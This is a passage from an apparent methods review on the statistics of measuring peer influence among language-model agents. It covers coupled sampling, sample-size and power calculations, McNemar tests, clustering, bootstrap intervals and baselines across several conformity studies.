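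Suppose a peer's message raises the chance that an agent answers A from 0.6 to 0.7, with B as the only other answer. If the agent's answers before and after the message are drawn independently, it gives A and then B with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and B and then A with probability 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The answers differ 46% of the time, although the message changed the probability of A by only 10 percentage points. If both draws use the same random numbers, the answers differ 10% of the time, and every change is from B to A.

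Coupling makes the estimate of the peer's effect much more precise. Both methods give an average effect of 10 points, but the variance of the difference between two answers is 0.45 with independent draws and 0.09 with coupled ones, so an experimenter would need five times as many independent pairs of runs to reach the same precision. With more than two answers, coupling works slightly less well. If the probabilities of A, B and C go from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the coupled answers differ about 11% of the time.

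*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) uses the Gumbel-max method to generate what a model would have written if an earlier part of its text had been different but the random numbers had been the same. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Benz et al., 2025) gives different models the same random numbers and shows that comparing them on benchmark questions can then take fewer samples.

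Separate calls cannot show whether an agent would have changed its answer on a particular occasion without its peer. Coupled runs give a definite answer, but it depends on how the runs are coupled. One could instead link the two runs so that random numbers favouring A in one favour B in the other. The agent would still give A 60% of the time without the message and 70% with it, but its two answers would differ 70% of the time. No record of answers can show which way of linking the runs is correct. With two options, the Gumbel-max method also guarantees that a message that raises the score gap in favour of A never moves the agent from A to B, so the method cannot test whether such a message ever does so.

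The gain in precision shrinks when agents write out their reasoning. The peer's message slightly changes the scores of every later token, so at each step the two runs may pick different words. If the chance of this is 1% per token, only about 13% of pairs will still be identical after 200 tokens. Once the texts differ, the model is scoring continuations of different texts, and a random number that favours a given word no longer has the same effect in both runs. If the answers were effectively independent from then on, the two runs in the example above would differ about 40% of the time, not much less than the 46% without coupling.

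Coupling also requires control over how the software draws each token. Some hosted services accept a seed, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, but rounding differences can still make two runs diverge. Experimenters who run the model on their own machines can couple the runs properly. Coupling works best when the agent answers in a word or two, but then they can usually read the answer probabilities directly and need no draws. When agents reason at length before answering, neither method removes much of the noise, and experimenters have to average it out over more questions and runs.

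## How many questions and reruns a study needs

A study of peer influence can reduce noise by testing more questions or by running each question more times. The effect of peers varies between questions, so an estimate depends partly on which questions the experimenter chose. It also depends on randomness in the model's sampled answers. Reruns average out this randomness, but they don't reduce the error from testing too few questions.

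### Variation between questions and between reruns

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the calculation for language models, treating a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set. Suppose a study runs each of *n* questions *k* times with peers and *k* times without. For each question, it subtracts the flip rate without peers from the flip rate with them, and then it averages these differences. The variance of that average is

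$$\frac{B + W/k}{n}$$

*B* is the variance between questions in the true effect of peers. *W* is the variance within a question, which is the noise in the difference between conditions when each has one run. If the agent flips with probability *r* when alone and *s* with peers, *W* is the average of *r*(1 − *r*) + *s*(1 − *s*) across questions.

The table shows the standard error, which is the square root of this variance, for two invented cases. In both, *B* and *W* add up to 0.32, close to the total in the main GPT-4o experiment.

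| Design | Mostly rerun noise (*B* = 0.04, *W* = 0.28) | Mostly differences between questions (*B* = 0.24, *W* = 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 questions, 1 run per condition | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| 100 questions, 10 runs per condition | 2.6 points | 5.0 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run per condition | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

The last two designs use the same number of calls, and the one with more questions gives the more precise estimate in both cases. This holds in general because, with a fixed number of runs *N* = *nk*, the variance is (*kB* + *W*)/*N*, which is lowest when *k* is 1. If another question takes no more resources than another rerun, adding the question is always the better choice.

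Reruns make sense when the experimenter has run out of questions. Miller gives an example with 198 questions, which happens to be the size of GPQA-Diamond. Going from one run to ten lowers the smallest difference the study can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (Miller's example uses a between-question variance of 1/9, but the stated assumptions give 1/12, which would make the figures about 12.9 and 6.8.)

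Reruns can also pay off when questions are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the number of runs that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

$$k^* = \sqrt{\frac{W}{B} \times \frac{\text{cost of another question}}{\text{cost of another rerun}}}$$

A debate experiment can use only questions on which the agents disagree, so the calls needed for each question include those made to find it. Hao and colleagues made 24,500 first-round calls to find 1,048 such questions for GPT-4o, or about 23 calls per question. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, they needed about 174 calls per question.

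### Which kind of variation is larger?

Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited reruns would therefore narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model's score and 23% for the least consistent model's.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that the noise from rerunning a model usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, comparing two models problem by problem and averaging over reruns lowered the smallest detectable difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

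Zhou and colleagues measure one model's score, which depends heavily on how many hard problems the benchmark contains. Wang measures the difference between two models on the same problems, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Temperature also matters, since on one benchmark Wang found that the choice of questions contributed more noise than reruns at a temperature of 0.2 and less at 0.8. Zhou and colleagues mostly used 0.3.

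A peer-influence study compares an agent with itself on the same questions, so it is closer to Wang's case. But *B* could still be large if peers change the agent's answers to some questions and not others. The experimenter can check this with a pilot that runs each condition two or three times, since a single run cannot separate *B* from *W*. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a rough estimate of the split.

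Rerun noise often comes from only some of the questions. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, 16 of 32 test cases gave mixed results over five runs of the same model setup. An experimenter can save calls by rerunning the questions with mixed results more often than the others, as long as every question keeps the same weight in the final average.

If a claim covers only the questions in the benchmark, *B* drops out and only rerun noise matters. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on the same 500 tasks. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the benchmark, and a 1-point improvement about 36. These runs would not show that the improvement extends to other tasks.

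### The test on pairs that changed in only one condition

When each agent-question pair has one call with peers and one without, the standard test is McNemar's. It uses only the discordant pairs, those that flipped in one condition but not in the other. If peers have no effect on the flip rate, a discordant pair is equally likely to have flipped in either condition. With *b* pairs that flipped only with peers and *c* that flipped only alone, the test statistic is

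$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

A *z* value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level, meaning a difference this large would occur less than 5% of the time if peers had no effect. The GPT-4o counts from the earlier two-by-two table, 1,094 and 581, give *z* = 12.5.

Small studies have to choose among versions of the test. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared them in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. The exact version, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, was too cautious, giving a false positive only 2.0% of the time on average when it should have allowed up to 5%. They recommend either the formula above or the "mid-*p*" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed count from the exact *p*-value. In one medical data set with 16 discordant pairs in one direction and 6 in the other, the exact version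 gave *p* = 0.053, the formula gave 0.033 and the mid-*p* version gave 0.035.

To plan a study, the experimenter needs two guesses, the share of pairs that will be discordant, *d*, and the difference between the flip rates, δ. The number of independent pairs is then

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2}$$

For a test at the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. Medical researchers use this formula to plan comparisons of two tests on the same patients, as in *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment*. The free program G*Power does a similar calculation. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* explains that the program takes the discordant share and an odds ratio as inputs.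 Here the odds ratio is *b*/*c*.

In the GPT-4o experiment, 21.0% of pairs flipped only with peers and 11.2% flipped only alone. That makes *d* about 0.32 and δ about 0.099, so a new study would need about 257 independent pairs to detect the same effect.

Smaller effects need far more pairs. With the same discordance, a 5-point effect takes about 1,010 pairs and a 3-point effect about 2,800. Lower discordance reduces the number needed. If only 12% of pairs were discordant, the original 9.9-point effect would need about 94 pairs. Sharing random numbers between the conditions, where the software allows it, saves runs by lowering discordance.

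The study should be large enough to detect the smallest effect that would matter, because a smaller study will probably miss that effect and will exaggerate it if it finds it. If the true effect is 3 points, a study with 257 pairs has only about a 14% chance of a significant result. The estimate would have to reach about 7 points to be significant, so any significant estimate in the right direction would be more than twice the true effect.

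### Five agents on one question

The 257 pairs have to be independent, for example one agent on each of 257 questions. Five agents answering the same question do not provide five independent observations, because they face the same difficulty and tempting wrong options. In a debate they also read one another's answers, so one agent's persuasive argument may change all the others' answers.

The usual correction multiplies the required number of observations by the design effect:

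$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here *m* is the number of agents per question, and ρ is the correlation between two agents' differences on the same question, where a difference is an agent's outcome with peers minus its outcome alone. If ρ is 0.3, five agents per question give a design effect of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2. The required number of pairs then rises from 257 to about 566, which takes 114 questions with five agents each.

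The 0.3 is only an illustration. In Hao and colleagues' results for strict conformity on MMLU-Pro, the interval that allows for clustering is about 1.2 times as wide as one that treats every pair as independent, which implies a design effect of about 1.4. On GPQA-Diamond, the two intervals have almost the same width. The correlation might differ for the excess flip rate, so a new study should estimate it from its own pilot.

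The main GPT-4o result remains significant after accounting for clustering. Even if the five agents on each question were perfectly correlated, giving a design effect of 5, *z* would still be about 5.6, down from 12.5.

Questions can also form clusters. Some benchmarks ask several questions about one passage or translate one question into many languages. Miller found that accounting for these clusters made the standard error about three times as large on DROP, a reading test, and nearly twice as large on a set of translated maths problems. Batra and colleagues wrote 610 of their 2,400 questions themselves, but based them on only 156 base items, many with several variants. Variants of one dilemma probably produce similar peer effects, so the base item may be a safer unit of analysis than the question.

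### Resampling whole questions

The question-level bootstrap accounts for clustering without a separate estimate of the correlation. From a study with 1,040 questions, the experimenter draws 1,040 at random with replacement, so some questions appear twice or more and others not at all. For each question drawn, the experimenter includes all of its data, from every agent, condition and rerun. The experimenter then calculates the excess flip rate from this sample and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval.

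Batra and colleagues used 2,000 such resamples, and Hao and colleagues used 20,000 for their main rates. Each resample keeps both conditions of a question together, so it also preserves the pairing.

Resampling individual answers would treat reruns and agents as if they were new questions. Zhou and colleagues found that intervals that pooled all five runs of 99 problems were about half as wide as they should have been for claims about new problems. With the correct intervals, the data could not separate 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on their leaderboard. For claims about those 99 problems alone, the pooled intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because they included differences in difficulty between problems as noise.

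The small margins on Laustsen and colleagues' influence scores account only for rerun noise, not for variation between texts, so they apply only to the texts tested. For example, 46 instances make up a seventh of Gemma 3 27B's commonsense score with Qwen2.5 72B. If the true influence has a standard deviation of 0.4 across those instances, that variation alone adds a margin of about 0.017 to the score for claims about other questions.

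### Claims about a single question

Sometimes the claim concerns one question, such as whether a peer's message can change an agent's answer to a particular safety request. More questions are no help here, so the precision has to come from reruns. The runs in the two conditions are separate draws, so the experimenter compares two independent proportions, $p_0$ without the message and $p_1$ with it. With $\bar p$ for their average, the number of runs per condition is

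$$k = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

| Chance of the peer's answer without and with the message | Runs per condition for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | 294 |
| 20% and 40% | 82 |
| 20% and 50% | 39 |
| 20% and 80% | 10 |

The formula is approximate. With the exact permutation test from the earlier section, detecting a change from 20% to 50% takes about 45 runs per condition.

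Work on coding agents suggests similar numbers for single tasks. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents one machine-learning task and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. Results typically varied more between runs of the same combination than between the averages of the six combinations. When they compared two combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

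### Peer messages are samples too

A peer writes a different argument each time it is rerun, and some versions persuade better than others. If the experimenter reuses one saved message in every rerun, the study measures the effect of that message. More reruns make this estimate more precise, but they do not show the effect of a typical message from the peer.

Suppose a peer's messages raise an agent's chance of answering B to 30%, 50% or 70%, depending on the wording, and the three kinds of message are equally common, so the average is 50%. An experimenter who runs one message 39 times will get a good estimate of that message's percentage but won't know whether it is low, average or high for the peer's messages. As an estimate of the average, it has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Using a new message in each of the 39 runs reduces the standard error to 8 points, and the only extra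 work is writing the messages.

A study with many questions can use a new message for each one. Averaging over the questions then also averages over the messages, and the question-level bootstrap includes variation from both. This fails if all the questions share some wording, such as a fixed sentence that introduces the peers, because even a thousand questions would test only one version of it. The study should therefore use several versions of any shared wording.

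Upsampling can also make a result depend on very few messages. In the study by Laustsen and colleagues, if a peer chose the opposing label just twice, all ten second-round answers depend on only two explanations.

Hao and colleagues show how much a study's materials can affect its results. They had a peer give a wrong answer and either assert that it was correct or add text that sounded like reasoning but did not solve the problem. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.8% of the time after the assertion and 78.2% after the empty reasoning. This gap varied in further tests with other cases and materials. In every test, wrong arguments written for the specific question raised adoption above the level for empty reasoning, so that finding is more likely to hold for new messages.

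### Many comparisons and early stopping

An experimenter who makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false positive if none of the effects is real. *CausalOdyssey* (2026) gives an example of chance differences. The system uses several agents to find possible rare diseases for a patient, and the researchers reran it with one agent removed at a time. The removed agents worked only after the ranking was finished, so removing them could not have changed it. Yet across six comparisons on 624 patients, the share with the right disease in first place differed by up to 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test gave *p* = 0.063 for the largest difference, which could easily have been mistaken for a real effect that narrowly missed significance.

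The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With six comparisons, each has to reach *p* < 0.0083, and the number of pairs needed rises from 257 to about 398. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. The experimenter sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/*m*. That result and all those before it count as significant.

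For example, if five comparisons give p-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.045 and 0.30, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and the first three results pass. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.01 for all five, so only the first would pass.

Batra and colleagues use this procedure within each family of tests. When they screen many candidates, they select on one half of the questions and confirm on the other, so a candidate's chance success in the first half doesn't count toward its confirmation.

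Checking the results during the study causes a similar problem. Language-model calls are cheap and quick, so an experimenter can easily keep adding questions until the difference becomes significant. If peers have no effect and the experimenter tests after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14%, not 5%. The experimenter should fix the number of questions in advance or use a stricter significance threshold at every check (about 0.016 for five checks). Adding reruns only to questions that look promising is also a mistake, unless the new runs replace the runs used to pick those questions.

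### When a difference is not significant

A non-significant result may only mean that the study was too small. The confidence interval shows which effects remain possible. Hao and colleagues compared a peer that only stated a wrong answer with one that also asserted it was correct. GPT-4o adopted the answer 64.4% of the time in the first case and 64.8% in the second. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −5.8 to +6.4 points, so the assertion could have raised or lowered the rate by about six points.

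To show that peers have little or no effect, the experimenter has to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. The result passes an equivalence test if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one for each end of the range. With 32% discordance and a true effect of zero, showing that the effect is smaller than 3 points takes about 3,070 independent pairs for 80% power, which is more than it takes to detect a 3-point effect.

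### A worked plan

Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether reading peers' answers and reasoning makes GPT-4o agents in groups of five change their answers more often. The experiment uses MMLU-Pro questions on which the agents disagree, and the smallest effect of interest is 5 percentage points.

If 32% of pairs are discordant, the study needs about 1,010 independent pairs. A design effect of 2.2 raises this to about 2,220 pairs, or 444 questions with five agents each. The plan rounds this up to 450 questions. About 21% of questions divided the GPT-4o agents in the earlier experiment, so the first round needs about 2,110 questions to find enough of them.

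To choose the number of reruns, suppose that half of the 0.32 variance for each pair is rerun noise. With five agents per question and a correlation of 0.3, the average for one question has a variance of 0.32 × 2.2/5 = 0.141. Rerun noise contributes 0.16/5 = 0.032 of this, and rerunning the question can't reduce the other 0.109. Finding a usable question takes about 23 calls, and rerunning it with all five agents in both conditions takes 10. The formula for *k*\* gives 0.8, so one run per condition is best. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose copies rarely disagree, the same assumptions give 2.3, so two runs would be better.

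The plan still includes a second solo call for each pair, which provides the placebo rate for strict conformity and shows how much the agents vary when they reconsider alone. A third condition replaces the peers' messages with neutral text of the same length. Each question uses the messages its own agents wrote, and the experimenter randomly assigns each question to one of several prompt wordings.

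| Stage | Questions | Calls per question | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot: first round | 235 | 5 | 1,175 |
| Pilot: second round, alone and with peers, two calls each | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Main study: first round | 2,110 | 5 | 10,550 |
| Main study: alone, two calls | 450 | 10 | 4,500 |
| Main study: with peers' messages, one call | 450 | 5 | 2,250 |
| Main study: with neutral text, one call | 450 | 5 | 2,250 |
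| Total | | | 21,725 |

More than half of the calls go to finding questions on which the agents disagree. The pilot uses separate questions to check the assumptions about discordance, correlation and rerun noise. If the correlation is 0.6, for instance, the main study would need about 690 questions. The pilot should not be used to set the target effect, because its 50 questions can measure the effect only to within about 10 points.

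Before the main study, the experimenter fixes the number of questions and names the comparison between the peer condition and the solo calls as primary. The analysis uses the question-level bootstrap. With 450 questions, the 95% interval should extend about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate. If peers have no effect on the flip rate, the study has about a 76% chance of showing that the effect is smaller than 5 points in either direction.

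## How much reported peer influence exceeds the solo baseline

Studies report anything from negligible to overwhelming peer influence, partly because they use different baselines. One study compares the effect of peers with that of an agent reconsidering alone, another with that of a divided group of peers, and a third with the changes that appear when agents answer the same questionnaire twice. How much of a reported effect can be attributed to peers depends on the baseline.

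### Three models on the same questions

Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus the same 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. For each model, they then ran second rounds on the questions its copies had answered differently.

| Model | Agent-question pairs | Flip rate alone | Flip rate with peers' answers | Strict-conformity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5,200 | 37.0% | 46.9% | 29.3% |
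| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 705 | 11.9% | at least 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-Plus | 1,685 | 74.1% | 47.8% | 38.7% |

The strict-conformity rates for DeepSeek and Qwen are calculated from the published counts. So is DeepSeek's 19.3%, which means that at least that share of its pairs flipped with peers. In 136 of its 705 pairs, the agent kept its answer when alone but switched to a peer's answer after seeing it.

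GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus changed their answers almost equally often after seeing their peers' answers, but this was 10 percentage points more often than when re-asked alone for GPT-4o and 26 points less often for Qwen. Qwen's solo rate is too high for ordinary resampling to explain on most questions. A model that splits evenly between two answers would differ from its first answer in half of fresh runs, while Qwen changed its answer in almost three quarters of re-asks. Some questions may have had more than two likely answers, but the request to reconsider probably also acted as a hint that the first answer was wrong.

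The evidence of influence is cleanest for DeepSeek, whose excess flip rate is at least 7.4 points. At most 84 pairs flipped only when alone and at least 136 flipped only with peers, so McNemar's *z* is at least 3.5. Adjusting for the design effect of about 1.4 implied by GPT-4o's results lowers that bound to about 3.0.

Ranking the models by strict conformity would be misleading, because chance alone can produce a strict-conformity rate as high as the average solo flip rate. DeepSeek's solo rate of 11.9% is well below its strict-conformity rate of 21.9%, but GPT-4o and Qwen have solo rates above their strict-conformity rates. Qwen has the highest strict-conformity rate, but that rate alone does not show that peers influenced any of its agents.

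The excess flip rate also seems to change less than the raw rate when the prompt is reworded. When the researchers reworded the GPQA-Diamond prompts, GPT-4o's flip rate with peers fell from 46.5% to 41.4%. Its solo rate also fell, from 39.2% to 34.6%, so the excess changed only slightly, from 7.2 to 6.8 points.

### One wrong answer, four messages

Hao and colleagues also showed all three models the same 500 cases. In each case, the prompt presents the correct answer as the model's own, and a single peer backs a wrong answer. The table shows how often each model switched to the peer's answer.

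| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that solves nothing | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The rates in this table are hard to interpret. The researchers picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead, and in 193 of the 500, GPT-4o's real first answer was the same wrong answer the peer gave. Some of its switches may therefore have been returns to an answer it already favoured. DeepSeek's 20.0% and Qwen's 23.4% have no solo rates to compare them with.

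Comparing rows for the same model avoids most of these problems, because the question, the supposed earlier answer and the request stay the same. In all three models, adoption was higher with an argument about the question than with generic text, by 8.8 points for GPT-4o, 25.4 for DeepSeek and 18.0 for Qwen, and all three confidence intervals exclude zero. Generic text had no consistent effect compared with a bare claim of correctness. It raised adoption for GPT-4o but lowered it by 12.0 points for DeepSeek. The messages differ in length, so the quality of the argument may not explain the whole gain over generic text.

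On ordinary questions, the effect of peers can be small. In one study, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus were each shown three anonymous peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer, in 14,055 cases that both models had already answered correctly. GPT-4o abandoned its correct answer 5.05% of the time and Qwen3-Plus 2.91%. There is no solo rate for comparison, but the wrong majority added at most about five percentage points to GPT-4o's rate, even if the model would never have changed its answer alone.

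In the main experiment, GPT-4o agents facing similar opposition adopted a peer's wrong answer 41.6% of the time, but copies of the model had already disagreed on those questions. Most of the gap is probably due to the answers being unstable to begin with.

### Wrong peers, divided peers and undecided peers

*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* reports much larger effects in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,500 questions, read responses from six simulated peers and answered again. The researchers used greedy decoding and repeated the experiment with three random seeds, so sampling noise explains little or none of the result.

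The researchers' main comparison is between a unanimous group of six peers and a divided one, in which three peers give the correct answer and the other three each give a different wrong one. When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, compared with 15.6% when the peers were divided. When all six were right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, compared with 32.7% when the peers were divided. The researchers conclude that models are easier to mislead than to correct.

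The divided group is a poor baseline for that conclusion because it leans towards the correct answer. The 32.7% already includes help from three correct peers, so subtracting it understates what correct peers can do. For Qwen2.5-7B, this accounts for the entire asymmetry. Six wrong peers made it abandon 95.5% of its correct answers, and six correct peers made it fix 98.2% of its wrong ones, so it followed a unanimous group about equally in both directions. Relative to the divided group, these rates are increases of 91.4 and 42.6 points. The other three models abandoned correct answers more readily than they fixed wrong ones, though the researchers note that the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder.

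Another part of the experiment offers a better baseline because all six peers say they are unsure, so the prompt has the same form but no peer gives an answer. The table shows how often each model changed its answer, whether or not the change was harmful.

| Model | Six undecided peers | Divided peers | Six peers with the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4% | 31.6% | 87.6% |
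| Mistral-7B | 44.3% | 59.6% | 68.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.1% | 13.2% | 21.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | 39.5% | 76.7% |
| All four | 25.3% | 33.9% | 63.0% |

Models changed their answers 38 percentage points more often when peers were unanimously wrong than when peers were undecided. With divided peers the difference was only 9 points, and Llama changed fewer answers than it did with undecided peers. Reading six expressions of doubt might itself make a model doubt its answer, in which case the excess over a true no-peer baseline is larger than these figures suggest. Mistral and Llama changed about 44% of their answers when no peer proposed an alternative, so their raw flip rates would greatly overstate conformity.

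The experiment also tests titles such as "team leader". As the number of titled peers rose from one to five, models switched to the titled peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often. But the untitled peers always gave the opposite answer, so the share of peers supporting the titled peers' answer also rose, from one in six to five in six, which could explain the whole increase. Adding a title to one member of the divided group is a cleaner test, and it raised harmful revisions by only 5 points, from 15.6% to 20.6%.

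Telling models to think step by step reduced harmful revisions from 63.9% to 36.5% when six peers unanimously backed a wrong answer (both figures average over groups with and without a titled peer). It also made the models less likely to accept corrections, so written reasoning seems to have made them hold on to their first answers, right or wrong.

### Clones that talk for thirty rounds

The experiments so far test whether an agent changes an answer that its peers have discussed. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) tested whether conversation also changes answers on unrelated subjects. They formed committees of eight copies of Qwen3-122B and asked them to divide a budget. Half of the copies received one private brief and half another, and over 30 rounds each copy talked one-on-one with others that had the same brief.

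Every copy rated itself from 1 to 5 on a ten-item personality questionnaire before and after the experiment. The researchers measured drift by summing the absolute changes in the five personality trait scores. Random variation in the answers also produces drift, so the measure needs a baseline.

That baseline is a retest in which copies with the same briefs fill in the questionnaire twice and never talk to each other. To control for the amount of text the agents produce, a further condition has each copy reason alone about the budget for 30 rounds, with as many model calls as in the conversations.

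| Between the two questionnaires | Drift, community grant | Drift, workforce budget |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.762 | 0.713 |
| Private reasoning | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Conversation | 1.680 | 1.625 |

Conversation increased drift by 0.917 over the retest in the grant scenario (p = 0.0008) and by 0.912 in the workforce scenario (p = 0.0039). The tests treat each committee as one observation, with eight committees that talked and five that did not. An increase of 0.9 is about 0.18 points per trait on a five-point scale.

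About 45% of the drift in the committees that talked would have appeared without any conversation. All of this baseline drift came from sampling, since it disappeared when Zheng and colleagues gave the questionnaire at temperature zero. The effect of conversation remained (1.227 and 1.094).

The retest rules out sampling noise, but it can't separate the effect of peers from the effect of generating text for 30 rounds. Private reasoning alone increased drift by 0.688 and 0.713 in the two scenarios, roughly three quarters of the full effect. Conversation added 0.230 in one scenario (p = 0.143) and 0.200 in the other (p = 0.392). The 95% intervals for these additions run from about zero or slightly below to about 0.5, so partners may have contributed something, but the experiment does not establish that they did. Private reasoning is a closer match to a no-peer condition than the retest is,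 and by that standard most of the reported interaction effect occurs without a peer.

Zheng and colleagues also compared conversation with the plain retest in five other models.

| Model | Retest drift (grant, workforce) | Increase, grant | Increase, workforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.39, 0.70 | +0.112 (p = 0.11) | +0.003 (p = 1.00) |
| Llama-4-Scout | 1.23, 0.50 | +0.533 (p = 0.11) | +1.125 (p = 0.0008) |
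| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.55, 1.69 | +1.645 (p = 0.0008) | +1.289 (p = 0.0008) |
| Seed-2.0-mini | 1.59, 1.00 | +0.631 (p = 0.0008) | +0.836 (p = 0.0008) |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4.15, 4.15 | +0.108 (p = 0.81) | +0.295 (p = 0.48) |

All ten differences are positive, but they range from almost zero to larger than the original effect. GPT-4.1-mini answered steadily in the retest and drifted hardly any more after 30 rounds of conversation. GLM-4.7-Flash, by contrast, is uninformative because its answers to an identical prompt differed by 4.85 on average, not far from the 5.67 expected of random answers, which left little room for conversation to add anything. The two models look alike from their p-values alone. None of the five models was tested with a private-reasoning control, so even DeepSeek's large increase may come more from generating text than from its partners' influence.

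The paper's title also claims that interaction stops copies from being independent observations. If so, copies in the same committee should resemble one another more after talking. They did not on the drift measure, where the correlation within committees was −0.079 and 0.034 after conversation, compared with 0.129 and 0.043 among copies that had never talked. These estimates are very imprecise because each comes from only five to eight committees. It is still safer to treat each committee as one observation, since its members share a history.

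### Small nudges that accumulate

The song experiment by Hashemi and colleagues measures influence on a whole population. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing anyone else's choices. Other agents were split into 16 "worlds" of 720 agents each, and saw how often earlier agents in their world had recommended each song. Eight worlds listed the songs in random order, and the other eight sorted them by popularity.

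The researchers call outcomes unpredictable if a song's share of recommendations differs between worlds that started out the same. To measure how much shares differ by chance, they randomly split the 1,440 independent agents into two halves of 720, compared the halves, and averaged the results over 1,000 splits. This baseline should be low because each half contains many choices. If each agent recommended two songs, a typical song would receive about 2.1% of the recommendations, and its share would differ between the halves by about 0.4 percentage points.

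Unpredictability was close to zero among independent agents, and visible counts raised it in every model. The increase was significant at p < 0.001 in 25 of the 26 combinations of model and list order, and at p < 0.05 in the other (DeepSeek-R1 with a random order). Recommendations also became concentrated on fewer songs. The Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs are equally popular and close to one when a single song gets all the recommendations, rose from 0.446 to 0.706 with a random order and 0.794 with a sorted list.

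The comparison between worlds also addresses an objection to most prompt experiments, which is that changing the prompt, here by adding counts, might itself shift agents' tastes. Worlds of the same kind used the same prompts, so a general shift in taste would have affected them all alike. Their choices could diverge only because different songs happened to gain early recommendations. For Gemma 3 4B with a sorted list, the choices of the first 30 agents correlated at 0.998 with those of all later agents in the same world, while the independent agents' choices correlated at only 0.118 with those in these worlds.

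This is clear evidence of influence, but it does not measure how strongly any one agent conforms, because each agent acts once and a slight preference for popular songs can add up over hundreds of agents. The experiment also does not test whether agents follow other agents or simply favour larger numbers. Hu and Qu's prompts without a speaker raise the same question about conformity in general.

The effect depends on the task and the model. Letting agents read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four reduced unpredictability but did not change the overall pattern. Unpredictability relative to the independent baseline was lower for models that scored higher on a general capability index (rank correlations of −0.73 for sorted lists and −0.72 for random ones). With a sorted list, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly less unpredictable than the people in the original human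 experiment, who chose among songs by unknown bands.

### Which effects survive a baseline

The table lists these results with two from earlier sections. The last column shows only whether the difference is larger than chance would produce, not what caused it.

| Study and model | Temperature | Compared with | Runs | With peers | Comparison | Beyond chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues, GPT-4o | 0 | Reconsidering alone | One call per condition, 5,200 pairs | 46.9% flips | 37.0% | Yes |
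| Hao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apparently 0 | Reconsidering alone | One call per condition, 705 pairs | At least 19.3% flips | 11.9% | Yes |
| Hao and colleagues, Qwen3-Plus | Apparently 0 | Reconsidering alone | One call per condition, 1,685 pairs | 47.8% flips | 74.1% | Yes, with fewer flips |
| Hu and Qu, six small models | No sampling | Plain re-ask | One reading per prompt | 57.4% harmful revisions | 10.3% | Yes |
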